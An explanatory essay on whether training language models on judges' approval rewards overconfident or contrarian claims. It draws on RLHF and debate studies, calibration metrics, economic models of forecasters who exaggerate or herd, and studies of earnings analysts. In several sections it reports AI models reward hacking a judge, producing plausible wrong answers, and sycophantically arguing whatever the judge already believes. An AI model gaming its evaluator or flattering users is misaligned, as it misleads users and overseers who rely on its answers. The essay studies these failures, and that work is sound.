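# Does training AI on persuasiveness reward bold, overconfident claims?

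## Training on a judge's approval, and what calibration means

A language model first learns by predicting text. Its developers then train it on feedback. The model writes an answer, a judge rates it, and an algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. The judge may be a person, a model built to predict what people prefer, or another language model, and it often cannot check whether the answer is true. Such training might therefore favour answers that merely sound right, including claims that seem insightful but go beyond the evidence.

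Suppose a user asks why a medieval port declined. Historians usually say that the harbour silted up, but a less familiar account blames a new toll. Given the model's evidence, there is a 70% chance that silt was the main cause and a 30% chance that the toll was. The model can boldly state that the toll caused the decline. It can hedge by saying that most historians blame the silt but that there is perhaps a 30% chance they are wrong. Or it can give the standard account and leave out the toll. An examiner who knew the truth would mark the bold answer wrong in 70% of such cases. A judge who knows nothing about medieval ports can assess only the text, and might find the bold answer fresh, the hedge evasive or the standard account reassuring.

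### How approval becomes reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a single score R(x, y). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training loss:

−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

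Here y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r is the one the rater rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if raters keep choosing a false answer, the reward model learns to score it higher.

The model in training, which researchers call the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

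E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and β sets the strength of that penalty. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), updates the policy on the rated pairs without a separate reward model. With either method, ground truth (the correct answer, established independently of the judge) affects training only as far as the raters know it or look it up.

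In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge provides the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a smaller, frozen model as judge. The judge read the question and the trained model's visible solution, but not its private reasoning, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes gave 0.75. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training, except in a comparison run where the reward came from an answer checker.

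Consultancy gives the judge more information, but all of it comes from a single model that argues for an answer with no opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the consultant and the judge took three turns each, with the judge asking questions, and then the judge picked an answer. The study involved no training. A developer training a consultant would reward it whenever the judge picked its answer, true or false. Experimenters often choose questions with an answer key so that they can count how often the judge is right, but this study used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no answer key.

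Debate adds an opponent to the training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of the policy wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and the judge read the question, the solution and the critique before voting. The solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, so one gained only when the other lost. Here too, the reward did not use ground truth. The critic is meant to point out errors the judge would have missed, and in this experiment debate did reduce reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

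### What calibration measures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. That is 70%, so the model is calibrated on those questions. If it got only 20 right, or 40%, it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

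Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test. The experimenter sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If we add to DeVilling's 50 answers another 50 at 90% confidence, of which 30 are right, the gap is 0 in the first bin and 0.30 in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. ECE doesn't depend on the sign of the gap, so a high ECE can come from too little confidence as well as too much. It also doesn't measure how well a model tells true claims from false ones. If 30 of 100 claims are true, a model that assigns 30% confidence to every claim gets a perfect ECE of zero.

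The Brier score does take that into account. For each claim it is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting their true belief. If a claim has probability q of being true, the expected score for stating p is

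q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. For the port, q is 0.3. Stating the toll theory as certain costs 0.70 on average, ruling it out costs 0.30, and giving it 30% costs 0.21. A developer who could wait for the truth and pay by the Brier score would therefore favour the hedge, with the standard account not far behind. Approval from a judge who never learns the truth carries no such guarantee.

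Leng and colleagues distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to its own output from the confidence it states when asked. DeVilling adds a third place to look for confidence, the wording of the answer. If all 50 of those trivia answers read "The answer is X", a user who trusts the wording will be wrong 30% of the time, however well calibrated the model's probabilities and stated scores are. DeVilling's paper is a philosophical argument and reports no measurements, but the distinction matters when reading papers that do. An experiment on confidence scores from 0 to 10 does not show how the wording of answers changes.

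### Three behaviours that are easy to confuse

A model may overstate its confidence in a conventional claim, so that only its tone is wrong. DeVilling imagines a model that is 60% sure that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, but states it flatly.

Exaggeration means reporting a view further from the consensus than one's own evidence supports. If most economists expect growth of 2% and a forecaster's own evidence points to 2.5%, a published forecast of 4% is an exaggeration, even though the forecaster does expect growth above 2%. Economists have models of contests in which forecasters benefit from exaggerating, even when they know their evidence doesn't support the forecast they publish.

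A speaker can also argue against the consensus without believing the argument. A contrarian claim is one that opposes the consensus, and the speaker may or may not have good evidence for it. To show that the speaker doesn't believe it, an experimenter needs an independent measure of belief. Carro and colleagues asked four language models 300 subjective questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook clashed with its belief, and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were willing to argue for what they did not believe, but they did so sycophantically, by telling the judge what the judge already thought.

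The bold answer about the port falls between these last two cases. The model's evidence may favour the toll more than historians do, which makes the answer an exaggeration, but the evidence still makes the toll the less likely cause.

Evidence for one of these behaviours is not evidence for the others. Leng and colleagues found that, after preference training, models' stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale on a multiple-choice test of common sense. That is good evidence of overstated confidence, but not of unusual opinions. Models can also learn contrary behaviour from examples, without a judge who favours it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a test of models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users' mistaken suggestions. When a user tentatively offered the right answer to a question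 the model had got wrong, these models accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

### The causal chain, and how much of it anyone has tested

Training on a judge's approval leads to bold overclaiming only if judges favour some feature of answers, that feature is not tied to truth, and training amplifies it. Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down hedged answers but had no preference for words that strengthen a claim. This dislike of doubt would hurt the hedge about the port, but it would not help the toll theory against the standard account, because that would take a preference for boldness.

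*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether the features a judge favours are tied to truth. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning and so kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. This inflation did not appear in a control run that used the same algorithm and data but rewarded matches with the true answer, so the cause was training on the judge's approval, not preference training as such. The model learned to produce plausible wrong arithmetic, which is some way from making bold claims.

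Shapira and colleagues work out the amplification step. Under the RLHF objective above, the ideal trained policy is the starting policy with each answer reweighted by its reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y))

Suppose the starting policy gives the bold answer about the port 10% of the time, and that this answer scores one point higher than the alternatives. Its share rises to about 23% with β = 1 and about 45% with β = 2. In general, training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with the weight e^(βr) across the starting policy's own answers. When training is light, a trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it.

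If the starting policy almost never makes contrarian claims, training has almost nothing to amplify. Even if most raters prefer such claims, training may not favour them, because a few comparisons that a contrarian answer loses overwhelmingly can outweigh many that it wins narrowly. For example, a type of answer that pleases most readers but that the occasional specialist always rejects could lose reward overall. The derivation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so real training may differ.

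The same paper comes closest to testing the complete chain, though for agreement with the user rather than confidence. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they then drew several replies from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Leng and colleagues found a similar pattern for stated confidence. Reward models scored an identical answer higher when it carried a higher confidence number, and ECE got worse after PPO.

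There appears to be no such study of contrarian claims as of December 2026. A study would need questions whose correct answers and consensus answers are both known, a judge's choices between unusual and standard answers that are equally likely to be true, a count of unusual answers before and after training, and a control like Zhou's. Several experiments have some of these parts.

The closest evidence is about the construction "X rather than Y", which has become a mark of AI-written text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human preferences and found that, with length held constant, raters had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of choosing a response if it contained the construction. Open reward models also favored it. But preference training did not increase its use in Tülu 3 8B, the one open model the study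 followed through its stages of training. When given the titles and abstracts of 2026 papers and asked to write the papers, the model used the construction 0.44 times per 1,000 words before preference training and 0.22 times after. This was one small model, with few instances to count. Commercial models use the construction far more, but their training data are private. The construction also doesn't always signal a bold claim, and can make a claim more cautious, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

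In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, with a panel of AI judges setting the reward. Experts rated its ideas as more novel than those of competing systems. However, the reward went to ideas that matched the abstract of a real accepted paper, so nothing in the set-up rewarded boldness. The researchers chose to reward similarity because language models recognise it more reliably than novelty.

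In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models purely for appealing to simulated voters, customers and social media users. In one of their models, the share of campaign messages with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. Populist rhetoric is often opposed to established opinion, but they did not measure distance from the consensus or calibration.

Other evidence points towards conformity. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that a model trained on a mixture of opinions favours the more common one more strongly than its share of the data would predict, on questions the training covered. Reasoning before answering generally weakened the effect. If most training answers about the port blame the silt, this effect would make the model less likely to blame the toll.

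## Economic models of experts who stand out or conform

Human experts also often depend on the approval of people who know less than they do. Economists have modelled when forecasters, managers and advisers report what they believe if they want to win a contest, impress an employer or please a boss. In some models the experts exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus, and in others they hide it.

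Experts can have an incentive to exaggerate even when none of them has special knowledge. Suppose a newspaper asks 100 historians why a medieval port declined, and promises to split a prize among those who name the right cause. They all think there is a 70% chance that the cause was silt and a 30% chance that it was a toll. If all 100 answer silt, each can expect 0.7% of the prize, while anyone who switches to the toll would have a 30% chance of winning all of it. Historians therefore keep switching until 70 answer silt and 30 answer the toll. At that point each can expect 1% of the prize with either answer, since 0.7/70 = 0.3/30, and 30 historians are stating as fact something they think is probably false.

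*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes the general form of this result, which earlier economists had derived. When many forecasters share the same information and only the most accurate win, the distribution of their forecasts matches the probabilities they all assign to the possible outcomes.

### A contest with a single prize

Forecasters usually also have some evidence of their own. Ottaviani and Sørensen modeled a contest among such forecasters, and Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen later included it in a broader model in their 2013 handbook chapter, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*.

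Many forecasters predict next year's economic growth, x. They share a prior belief, which is that x follows a normal distribution around a consensus value c with precision v. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high v means a consensus that leaves little doubt. Each forecaster also sees a private signal s, which equals x plus a random error, and t is the precision of that signal. The truthful forecast is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

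c + [t/(t + v)] · (s − c)

The forecasters submit their numbers at the same time. When the growth figure comes out, whoever is closest wins, and those who tie share the prize. With a very large number of contestants somebody is always exactly right, so a forecaster wins only by being exactly right too. The expected payoff from forecast f is therefore proportional to

(chance that x = f, given the signal) / (share of rivals who forecast f when x = f)

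The numerator is highest at the truthful forecast, while the denominator is highest at the consensus because every rival gives the consensus some weight. If growth turns out to be far from the consensus, few rivals will have forecast it correctly.

If the consensus is 2% growth, and v and t both equal 1 when growth is in percentage points, a forecaster whose signal is 4% has a truthful forecast of 3%. If all the rivals are truthful, publishing 3.1% instead lowers the chance of being exactly right by only 1%, because a bell curve is almost flat at its peak. The number of rivals who would share the prize falls by 10%, so the expected prize rises by about 10%. Moving half as far from the truthful forecast would lower the chance of being exactly right by a quarter as much and still give about half the gain, so some exaggeration always raises the expected prize against truthful rivals.

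In this example, the best reply to truthful rivals is 4%, which ignores the consensus. If the consensus were more than about 1.6 times as precise as the private signal, there would be no best reply, because moving further from the consensus would always raise the expected prize. But the rivals also have an incentive to move away from the consensus. As they do, fewer forecasts remain near it, and the gain from leaving it shrinks.

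To find where this settles, set c to zero and suppose that every rival puts weight a on the private signal. When growth is x, the rivals' forecasts then centre on a·x with variance a²/t. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a forecaster's payoff is

−[(t + v)/2] · [f − ts/(t + v)]² + [t(1 − a)²/(2a²)] · f²

The first term is the cost of moving away from the truthful forecast, and the second is the gain from having fewer rivals to share with. Setting the derivative to zero, and requiring that the best forecast use the same weight as everyone else's (f = a·s), gives

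va² + ta − t = 0

The positive solution is

a = [√(t(4v + t)) − t] / (2v)

This is the only equilibrium in which all forecasters use the same linear rule. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the weight a is always larger than the truthful weight, t/(t + v).

### How far the forecasters exaggerate

With v = t = 1, forecasters in the contest put a weight of 0.618 on private evidence instead of 0.5. A forecaster with a signal of 4% publishes 3.24%, where the truthful forecast is 3%. The mean squared error of a forecast with weight a is (1 − a)²/v + a²/t. The contest does little damage in this case, raising the error from 0.5 for truthful forecasts to 0.528. Repeating the consensus would give an error of 1.

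If the consensus is four times as precise as the private evidence (v = 4 and t = 1), the truthful weight is 0.2 and the contest weight is 0.39, so the same signal leads to a forecast of 2.78% instead of the truthful 2.4%. The mean squared error is 0.245, against 0.2 for truthful forecasts and 0.25 for repeating the consensus. Anyone who takes the published forecasts at face value therefore loses nine-tenths of the benefit of the forecasters' private evidence.

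Relative to the truthful weight, forecasters exaggerate most when their private evidence is weak and the consensus is strong. The contest weight is 1.24 times the truthful weight when the consensus and the private evidence are equally precise, 1.95 times when the consensus is four times as precise, and almost ten times when it is 100 times as precise. The same formulas imply that once the consensus is more than about 4.2 times as precise, contestants are less accurate than if they all repeated it.

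Exaggeration is hard to tell from sincere overconfidence, because an honest forecaster who overrated the evidence would publish the same numbers as a contestant. A truthful forecaster would use the contest weight a if the private signal had precision t/a. Contestants therefore report as if their evidence were 1.6 times as precise as it is in the equal case, and 2.6 times in the four-to-one case. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own estimate from published growth forecasts, which was a weight of 0.27 where the truthful weight was 0.13.

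Contestants in the model submit only a number, with no margin of error, so the model does not show whether they would also overstate their confidence if asked to report it.

### Experts who want to look well informed

In a second model, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a forecaster who wants a reputation for good information rather than a high rank. Employers and clients act as the judge. They see the forecast, later learn the true growth figure, and then update their opinion of the forecaster. The forecaster does not know her own ability.

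The truthful forecast has the smallest expected error, but it doesn't make the forecaster look best informed, because the judge tries to work back from the forecast to her private signal and assess how good that signal was. In the equal case, with a consensus of 2% and a signal of 4%, her truthful forecast is 3%. If she publishes it, a judge who trusts her infers that her signal was 4%. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects that signal to look one percentage point too high. If she publishes 2.5% instead, the judge infers a signal of 3%, which matches the growth she expects. To look well informed, she moves towards the consensus, and the weight on her evidence falls from t/(t + v) to its square. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the equal case, and from 0.2 to 0.04 in the four-to-one case.

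A judge who understands this incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value, but the forecaster still won't report honestly. If the judge corrected for shading and recovered the exact signal, the forecaster would again want the judge to infer a more moderate one. In equilibrium, the forecaster can credibly convey only part of what she knows. In the simplest version, she reveals whether her signal is above or below the consensus, but not by how much. In the equal case, the judge then expects growth of either 2.56% or 1.44%, forecasts that are right on average but imprecise.

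The table compares the results, using the formulas in Ottaviani and Sørensen's paper. The errors are those a reader would make by taking each forecast at face value.

| How forecasters report | Weight on own evidence (v = 1, t = 1) | Mean squared error | Weight on own evidence (v = 4, t = 1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| To win the contest | 0.62 | 0.528 | 0.39 | 0.245 |
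| To impress a trusting judge | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.04 | 0.232 |
| Saying only "above" or "below" | none fixed | 0.682 | none fixed | 0.218 |
| Repeating the consensus | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.250 |

When the consensus is weak, concern for reputation does more harm than the contest, because it leads forecasters to suppress evidence that readers need. When the consensus is strong, the contest does more harm, because private evidence is less useful and exaggerating it is more damaging.

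Marinovic and colleagues note that if the truth never came out, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always repeat the consensus. The judge would have only the consensus to compare their signals with, so any departure from it could look like noise.

The same pull exists when the question has only two answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose evidence points to the right answer a known share of the time, say 70%. Suppose the expert finds evidence that the toll, rather than silt, ruined the port. If historians gave silt a 60% chance beforehand, the evidence raises the toll's chance to 61%, and the expert does best to answer toll. If historians gave silt 80%, the evidence lowers that only to 63%. Because silt is still more likely and the expert expects the judge to learn the truth, the expert answers silt whatever the evidence shows.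 In general, the expert reports honestly only if the consensus gives neither answer a higher probability than the expert's average accuracy. Otherwise, the judge learns nothing new from the expert's answer, though it may well be right.

*Reputational cheap talk* also contains a case in which experts are mildly contrarian. If evidence comes in many degrees of strength and the consensus leans only slightly one way, some experts who lean the same way, but less strongly than the public, report that they lean the other way. An expert who thinks silt is 52% likely, when the public thinks it is 55% likely, might report that the toll is more likely. This effect is small and arises when the two answers are almost equally likely, but when the public strongly favours one answer, every expert wants to move towards it.

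### Where the two incentives balance

Most forecasters presumably care about both rank and reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the reputation payoff, raised to the power δ, by the contest payoff, raised to the power 1 − δ. The strength of the reputational concern is then θ = δ/(1 − δ). As θ rises, the weight on private evidence falls. It equals the truthful weight when

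θ = tv / [2(t + v)]

This balance point is 0.25 in the equal case, which gives reputation 20% of the total weight, and 0.4 in the four-to-one case, which gives it about 29%. Below the balance point forecasters exaggerate, and above it they shade towards the consensus. The shading increases until θ reaches t(t + v)/(2v), where the weight on private evidence is zero. Past that point forecasters can no longer convey exact forecasts, only vague ones.

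That upper limit is 1 in the equal case and 0.625 in the four-to-one case. So when the consensus is strong, cancelling the exaggeration takes more concern for reputation, and fairly little more than that silences the forecaster. Forecasts are truthful only if the mixture is exactly right, and nothing in the model pushes forecasters or judges towards that mixture.

### Copying or opposing an earlier speaker

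In the models so far, the experts all speak at once. When they speak in turn, a later speaker can copy or contradict an earlier one. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own.

In their model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers receive informative signals, and dumb managers receive noise. The crucial assumption is that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because some events are unpredictable for everyone. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* that smart agents "observe a piece of the same truth". Agreement therefore suggests that both managers are smart, and disagreement suggests that at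 least one is dumb. A follower who loses money can share the blame only if they copied the leader.

Ten years later Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the follower will usually copy the leader even if smart managers' errors are unrelated. Suppose an investment has a 55% chance of success and a typical manager's signal is right 70% of the time. The leader gets a good signal and invests, which raises the public estimate to 74%. The follower gets a bad signal, which brings her own estimate back to 55%. Success is still more likely than failure, so investing is the better way to look smart. She would be indifferent only if the initial chance were exactly 50%, and the original model had assumed a special case of this kind. The leader's choice has the same effect as a stronger consensus in the example of the port.

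Shared errors can still strengthen the tendency to herd. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, published in *Strategy Science*, presents a model in which decision makers herd more when experts' information is highly correlated. They herd less when they already have a high reputation, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome hurts them less.

Changing what the market pays for can reverse the result. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a smart manager loses nothing if the other manager is smart too. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume instead that an expert is most valuable when she is the only smart one. If the premium for being the only smart expert is large enough, the second expert always opposes the first, even when her own evidence agrees with him. Otherwise, herding may result.

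*Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games* (Yoon, 2007) leaves out reputation and rewards two forecasters directly for being right, which makes the calculation easier to follow. If both are right, each gains 1, and if both are wrong, each loses 1. If they disagree, the one who is right gains more than 1 and the other loses more than 1. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and the forecasters' signals are equally reliable.

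Suppose the reward for being right alone is 5, the penalty for being wrong alone is 2, and each signal is right 55% of the time. The leader reports his signal, and the follower's signal agrees, so their shared answer is about 60% likely to be right. Repeating it earns the follower 0.20 on average, but contradicting it earns her 0.81, because she has a 40% chance of getting the reward of 5. She therefore contradicts both signals and gives an answer that she thinks is probably false.

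If the signals were right 70% of the time, an answer that both signals supported would be about 84% likely to be right, and the follower would repeat it. As in the forecasting contest, poor evidence makes standing out more attractive. When the penalty for being wrong alone exceeds the reward for being right alone, the follower copies the leader whenever their signals conflict, however good her own information is.

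### Contradiction as a sign of ability

Experts may also contradict others even when there is no prize for being the only one who is right. In Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004), decision makers who care about their reputations contradict the prior consensus and other people's recommendations too often. An earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), stresses that the result requires neither a tournament nor competition between decision makers and their advisers.

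Levy's decision maker knows how able she is, which is the important difference from the reputational models above. People with better information have better reasons to depart from the consensus, and do so more often. In the forecasting model with v = 1, truthful forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.71 around the consensus if the private signal has precision 1, and 0.89 if it has precision 4. A large departure is therefore a sign of good information, so people with poor information have a reason to imitate it.

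Levy's decision makers may even refuse free advice, because asking for it could make them look less competent. If they do ask, an adviser who cares only about a good outcome but expects them to contradict him too readily slants his recommendation to compensate.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, follow one manager through a series of decisions about the same project. She wants to appear to be a fast learner, so early on she exaggerates her information. Later she becomes too conservative and will not change her investments in response to new evidence, because a large change would suggest that her earlier information had been poor. Neither the early exaggeration nor the later conservatism depends on a payoff that favours or penalises risk.

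The prediction reverses if forecasters instead learn about their own ability over time and the market learns the true outcomes. Beginners, who know little about how good they are, would stay near the consensus, while experienced forecasters would exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen draw this contrast in *The strategy of professional forecasting*.

Marinovic and colleagues consider forecasters who know how precise their signals are and a judge who also learns the truth. The pressures to conform and to exaggerate then work against each other. If the outcome is highly uncertain beforehand, a forecaster gains little by departing from the consensus, and so moves the forecast towards it. If the consensus is precise, departing from it is a stronger sign of special knowledge, so the forecaster exaggerates the difference.

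### Yes-men

All these experts address a public, whereas an employee often answers to one boss who has her own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why the employee may report what the boss thinks, even if the boss sincerely wants independent information.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* gives a simple version of the argument. A boss needs an estimate of some quantity, such as the best value for a design setting, and wants to reward an employee for working hard to measure it well. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only compare the employee's estimate with her own rough one, so she pays more when the two are close.

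Paying an employee for matching his boss's estimate can encourage careful measurement if he has no way to find out what that estimate is. When both estimates are noisy readings of the same quantity, with unrelated errors, the employee's best guess at the boss's number is his best guess at the true value, so he measures carefully and reports what he believes. Once he can find out what the boss thinks, he does better to study the boss, and the payment rewards agreement instead of good measurement.

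Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, and accept less effort, to keep its workers honest. The pressure to conform is also likely to make firms more centralised, because subordinates' reports are worth less.

In this model, a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment, but according to the blog post, most bosses with yes-men make their opinions plain. The post suggests this is because bosses have bosses too, who look for agreement between a manager and her staff as a sign of competence. That may be so, but the post offers no evidence beyond everyday observation.

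A yes-man agrees with whoever judges him, even against the consensus. If his boss is convinced that the toll ruined the port, the yes-man will blame the toll in his report, contradicting most historians. So a contrarian claim can be deferential. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a subordinate may reasonably follow an instruction that conflicts with his own evidence, because the instruction contains information. But if only he knows how accurate his evidence is, he may disobey to look competent.

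### What sets the direction

Rivalry alone does not make experts exaggerate. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider several experts who care about their reputations relative to one another. As long as their evidence is independent and they maximise expected utility, each has the same incentives as an expert with no rivals. Forecasters exaggerate in the forecasting contest because a correct forecast brings a smaller reward when other forecasters are correct too. A judge who instead rewarded each forecaster based on their own error, for example with the Brier score, would get truthful forecasts regardless of the number of rivals, but only if the judge kept to that rule and did not use the forecasts to guess at ability.

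A judge can't run an accuracy contest if the outcome is unknown. Experts' behavior then depends on what the judge takes as a sign of quality. Forecasters who know no more about their own ability than the judge does will repeat the consensus, while the managers in Prendergast and Stole's model, who know how good their information is, will exaggerate. Claims that can't be checked therefore don't necessarily become bolder. They do so only if the judge treats distance from the consensus as evidence of knowledge.

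The judge's existing beliefs can also affect which truths an adviser is willing to tell. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who has the same preferences among projects as the judge but, unlike the judge, places no value on rejecting them all. When the judge places moderate value on rejecting them all, the adviser tends to favour projects that will look better to the judge, even if another would be better for both.

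Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, show how a decision maker might get honest advice despite a strong consensus. They start from a case study of Nokia, where middle managers hid warnings about the iPhone from top managers who seemed confident in the company's strategy. Suppose everyone thinks a strategy has an 80% chance of being right, and advisers' evidence is right 70% of the time. If the decision maker always asks for advice, the advisers learn nothing about her own view from being asked, and they repeat the consensus. If she asks only when her own evidence, also right 70% of the time, points against the strategy, being asked lowers the advisers' estimate to 63%. That is below the 70% accuracy of their own evidence, so they report honestly.

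A decision maker who cares moderately about her reputation may behave this way without planning to, because she prefers not to ask for help when her evidence confirms what everyone thinks. If she cares too much about her reputation, she stops asking even when she needs help.

Finally, a judge may know that experts exaggerate and correct for it. In the equal case of the forecasting contest, a judge who sees a forecast of 3.24% can subtract the consensus of 2%, divide by 0.618, and add the 2% back to recover the private signal of 4%, and from that the truthful forecast of 3%. Marinovic and colleagues note that anyone who fully knows the model could always do this, and that contests may therefore yield more information than a concern for reputation does. A judge can undo predictable exaggeration, but cannot recover the exact signal from an expert who says only "above" or "below".

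To make this correction, though, the reader must know the consensus, the precision of both kinds of evidence, and that the forecaster was competing for a prize. Readers who expect everyone to exaggerate will underestimate an honest forecaster. If an honest forecaster published 3%, a reader who wrongly applied the contest correction would read it as 2.81%.

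## What happens with human analysts, advisers and pundits

Company earnings offer a good test of these models, because many analysts forecast the same figure and the company soon publishes it. But a forecast's distance from the consensus does not show whether the analyst was exaggerating or herding. An analyst far from the consensus may know more than the others, and analysts with similar forecasts may all have read the same reports.

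Researchers separate these cases by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, explain a test devised by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $2.00 a share, and an analyst forecasts $2.10. If that is her honest middle estimate, earnings are as likely to come in above $2.10 as below it, however good or bad her evidence is. If she really expects $2.05 and has exaggerated, earnings will fall short of her forecast more than half the time. If she really expects $2.20 and has moved her forecast towards the consensus, earnings will fall short of it less than half the time.

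The test measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. The average of these two shares is 50% for honest forecasters, higher for those who exaggerate and lower for those who herd. An unexpected boom lowers the first share and raises the second, so it doesn't distort the average.

### Analysts who exaggerate

Early studies found that forecasts cluster and concluded that analysts herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, object that these studies did not properly allow for shared information. Studies that did, by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues among others, found that analysts instead exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Their earnings forecasts tended to overshoot the actual figure when above the consensus and undershoot it when below. Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the test to more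 than 20,000 forecasts, over about two decades, of how many homes builders would start. Forecasters exaggerated in all three countries studied, and in Canada and the United States more exaggeration went with lower accuracy.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also measured the size of the effect. If an analyst gives her private evidence weight k when the most accurate weight is h, her expected error is

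(1 − h/k) · (forecast − consensus)

An honest analyst gives her private information the weight it warrants (k = h), so her forecast's distance from the consensus does not predict her error. But in almost 1.4 million forecasts from 1985 to 2001, distance did predict error, with a slope of 0.19. For every extra 10 cents between forecast and consensus, the forecast overshot by an extra 1.9 cents on average.

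These analysts exaggerated only good news, so their slope matches that of a forecasting contest with equally precise public and private evidence (1 − 0.5/0.618, or 0.19) only by coincidence. The contest would produce that slope on both sides of the consensus. Above the consensus, the analysts' slope was 0.75, so only a quarter of any extra distance showed up in earnings. Below the consensus it was −0.14, so analysts with bad news did not go far enough. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 67.4% were too high, while 41.2% of those below it were too low. These average 54.3%, which counts as mild exaggeration on the test by Bernhardt and colleagues.

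Chen and Jiang think that analysts lean towards good news to please the managers of the companies they cover. This tendency was stronger when the analyst's employer later won business underwriting the company's securities. A forecast well above the consensus can therefore look bold to investors while flattering the company's managers.

Chen and Jiang also tested whether analysts exaggerate on purpose or sincerely overrate their evidence. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast moved the consensus towards the true figure, which depends on the quality of the evidence and not on how much the analyst exaggerates it. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able exaggerated more. For forecasts above the consensus, the slope was 0.79 higher for an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability than for one at the 75th. Chen and Jiang infer that weak analysts know they are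 weak and gamble on standing out.

That inference is open to doubt, because an analyst who didn't realize her evidence was poor would give it the usual weight, which would also be too much. The other results are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast can bring their firm more commissions. They also weighted their evidence more accurately as the publication date approached, when investors were more likely to remember a mistake.

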